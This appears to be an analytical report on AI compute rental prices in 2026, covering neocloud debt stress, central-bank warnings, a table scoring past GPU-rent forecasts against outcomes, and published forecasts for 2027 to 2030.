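Hedge fund founder Ken Griffin compares AI data centres to the fibre-optic networks that telecommunications companies overbuilt around 2000. In IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'*, he says GPU rents would go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand, because renting out an installed chip for another hour costs its owner very little. A glut would probably lower the price of new chips too. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 64.9% to 56.9% in fiscal 2023, when its sales stopped growing, though write-downs of unsold stock caused part of the drop. If its margin fell from 75% to 57% and its costs stayed the same, its chip prices would fall by about 42%.

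President Trump's adviser David Sacks also warned of "dark GPUs" in August 2026, iXBT reported. But he thought a large glut was unlikely for now because data centres were hard to connect to power.

Much of the new building depends on borrowed money, unlike the hyperscalers' early spending. CoreWeave owes about $50 billion, and CNA's *CoreWeave's slump puts spotlight on debt behind AI boom* reports that the yield on one of its bonds passed 16% in October 2026. The price of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. Its shares fell more than 15% on 14 October. Nebius, Oracle and Dell also fell that day, and CNA's *AI infrastructure firms slump as US rate hike bets rise* links the falls to the prospect of higher interest rates. By late November CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 18%, according to Waters (2026) in *The Pump Before the Dump*,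 and Nvidia had cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion.

On 26 November the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread to others. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) says that some private credit funds had become more selective about which data centres they would finance. The Bank was assessing financial stability and did not forecast rents.

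A debt crisis affects rents in several ways, not all in the same direction. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its creditors or a new owner would keep renting out its chips, so rents need not change. Expensive credit raises the cost floor for new servers. In the earlier example, raising the interest rate from 9.33% to 16% adds about 32 cents, or 13%, to the cost of each busy hour. Expensive credit also delays new data centres, which would make a shortage last longer.

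Rents would fall if the crisis also reduced demand. AI developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money, and UDN reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Suppose companies that depend on investors make up 30% of demand and have to halve their use. Total demand would then fall 15%, and rents would fall 15% if e is 1 or 28% if e is 0.5.

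The venture capitalist David Cahn, in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, describes a larger version of this risk. The largest technology companies absorb the risk of weak demand for the whole supply chain, so if those companies cut back, orders would drop at every level.

### How dated forecasts turned out

Several forecasts from 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with what happened. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* and Barchart's *Stop Looking at Earnings* included forecasts of a fall, while SemiAnalysis and Tunguz (2026) expected rises. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* reports Elon Musk's view from October 2026.

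| Date | Forecast | What it assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Cast AI, in Techzine: a sharp fall within quarters | New chips would push old ones out of the market | One-year H100 rents rose 41% by April |
| December 2025 | Princeton CITP: H100s not worth running once Blackwell was widespread | Buyers could get enough Blackwells | Silicon Data's H100 price rose about 50% between January and August |
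| April 2026 | SemiAnalysis: rents more likely to rise than fall | AI tools return 5 to 10 times their cost, and chips stay scarce | H100 rents kept rising, but Blackwell contract prices fell in November |
| April 2026 | Tunguz: the B200 above $5 for the summer | Spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days | $4.22 on Ornn on 21 June, $5.50–5.80 on Silicon Data in August |
| May 2026 | Barchart: oversupply as data centres begun in 2024 and 2025 opened | New capacity would outgrow spending on compute | Rents rose through the summer |
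| October 2026 | Musk: SpaceX could rent out its compute "several times over" | Demand far above supply | SpaceX cut rates for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35% five weeks later |

New chips do the same work more cheaply, as the forecasts of a fall said, but those forecasts wrongly assumed that buyers could get the chips. The Barchart article also relied on H100 rents of $1.49 to $1.99 as evidence of a glut, the same month that Ornn's index reached a record $2.94.

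The forecasts of a rise did better, but they came after prices had begun to climb. Whether Tunguz's was right depended on the index and week used to check it. cnyes' *輝達股價落後AI族群 預測市場押注B200算力租金持續下滑* shows that Ornn's B200 price fell 31% from $6.11 in the three weeks after 30 May. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi then bet against a new high.

Most of these forecasters projected the latest trend forward. In October 2025, a forecast of no change in the one-year H100 rent would have been 29% below the actual rent six months later. A forecast based on the usual 24% yearly fall would have been 38% below it. Any new forecast should have to beat both simple rules on past data. Six forecasts from one year are too few to show who forecasts well, and none of them has covered a complete cycle of shortage and glut.

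### Published forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Sellers of compute expect the shortage to last. 고, of the Korean news agency Newspim, quotes Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, as expecting all data-centre capacity due in 2027 to sell out, and saying 2028 may be similar. His forecast assumes that companies will keep competing for capacity as they did in October 2026. He made it while Nebius's shares were falling, which gave him a reason to sound confident. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a Bank of America forecast of a shortage through 2029, but that forecast dates from April, before the November falls.

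Musk planned 13 gigawatts of compute at SpaceX by the end of 2027, while the investment firm ARK expected less than 8. He also said it was "not impossible" that new compute would pay for itself in six months in 2027. At the server costs given earlier, a six-month payback would require each GPU to earn about $9.60 every hour, before running costs. SpaceX's reduced rates for small customers, $10 to $12, are only just above that, and index prices for the B200 are well below it.

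CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports a more moderate view from New Street Research, an investment research firm. The firm interprets SpaceX's price cut as bringing small customers closer to the rates Anthropic and Google already paid. It expects SpaceX to nearly double its spending on AI processors in 2027 and to earn a long-run gross margin of 40% to 50% on its AI cloud business, so it assumes rents will stay well above costs.

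The research firm Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, according to CNA's *Why CoreWeave is in the crosshairs of the AI scare*. It also estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value if AI providers keep investing at their current pace, which would total $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030, and revenue fails to keep up. Neoclouds could merge or fail without any fall in rents, so the neocloud forecast is more about who will own the chips than about how much the chips will earn.

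Dwarkesh's scenario for 2028 is the most extreme. If AI has automated software engineering by then, he thinks compute could cost 15 times as much as in 2026. Rents would have to rise almost fourfold a year to reach that level. With supply growing threefold a year, demand at a constant rent would have to grow about 12-fold a year if e is 1, or sixfold if e is 0.5. The estimate of that demand growth for the year to April 2026 was about threefold.
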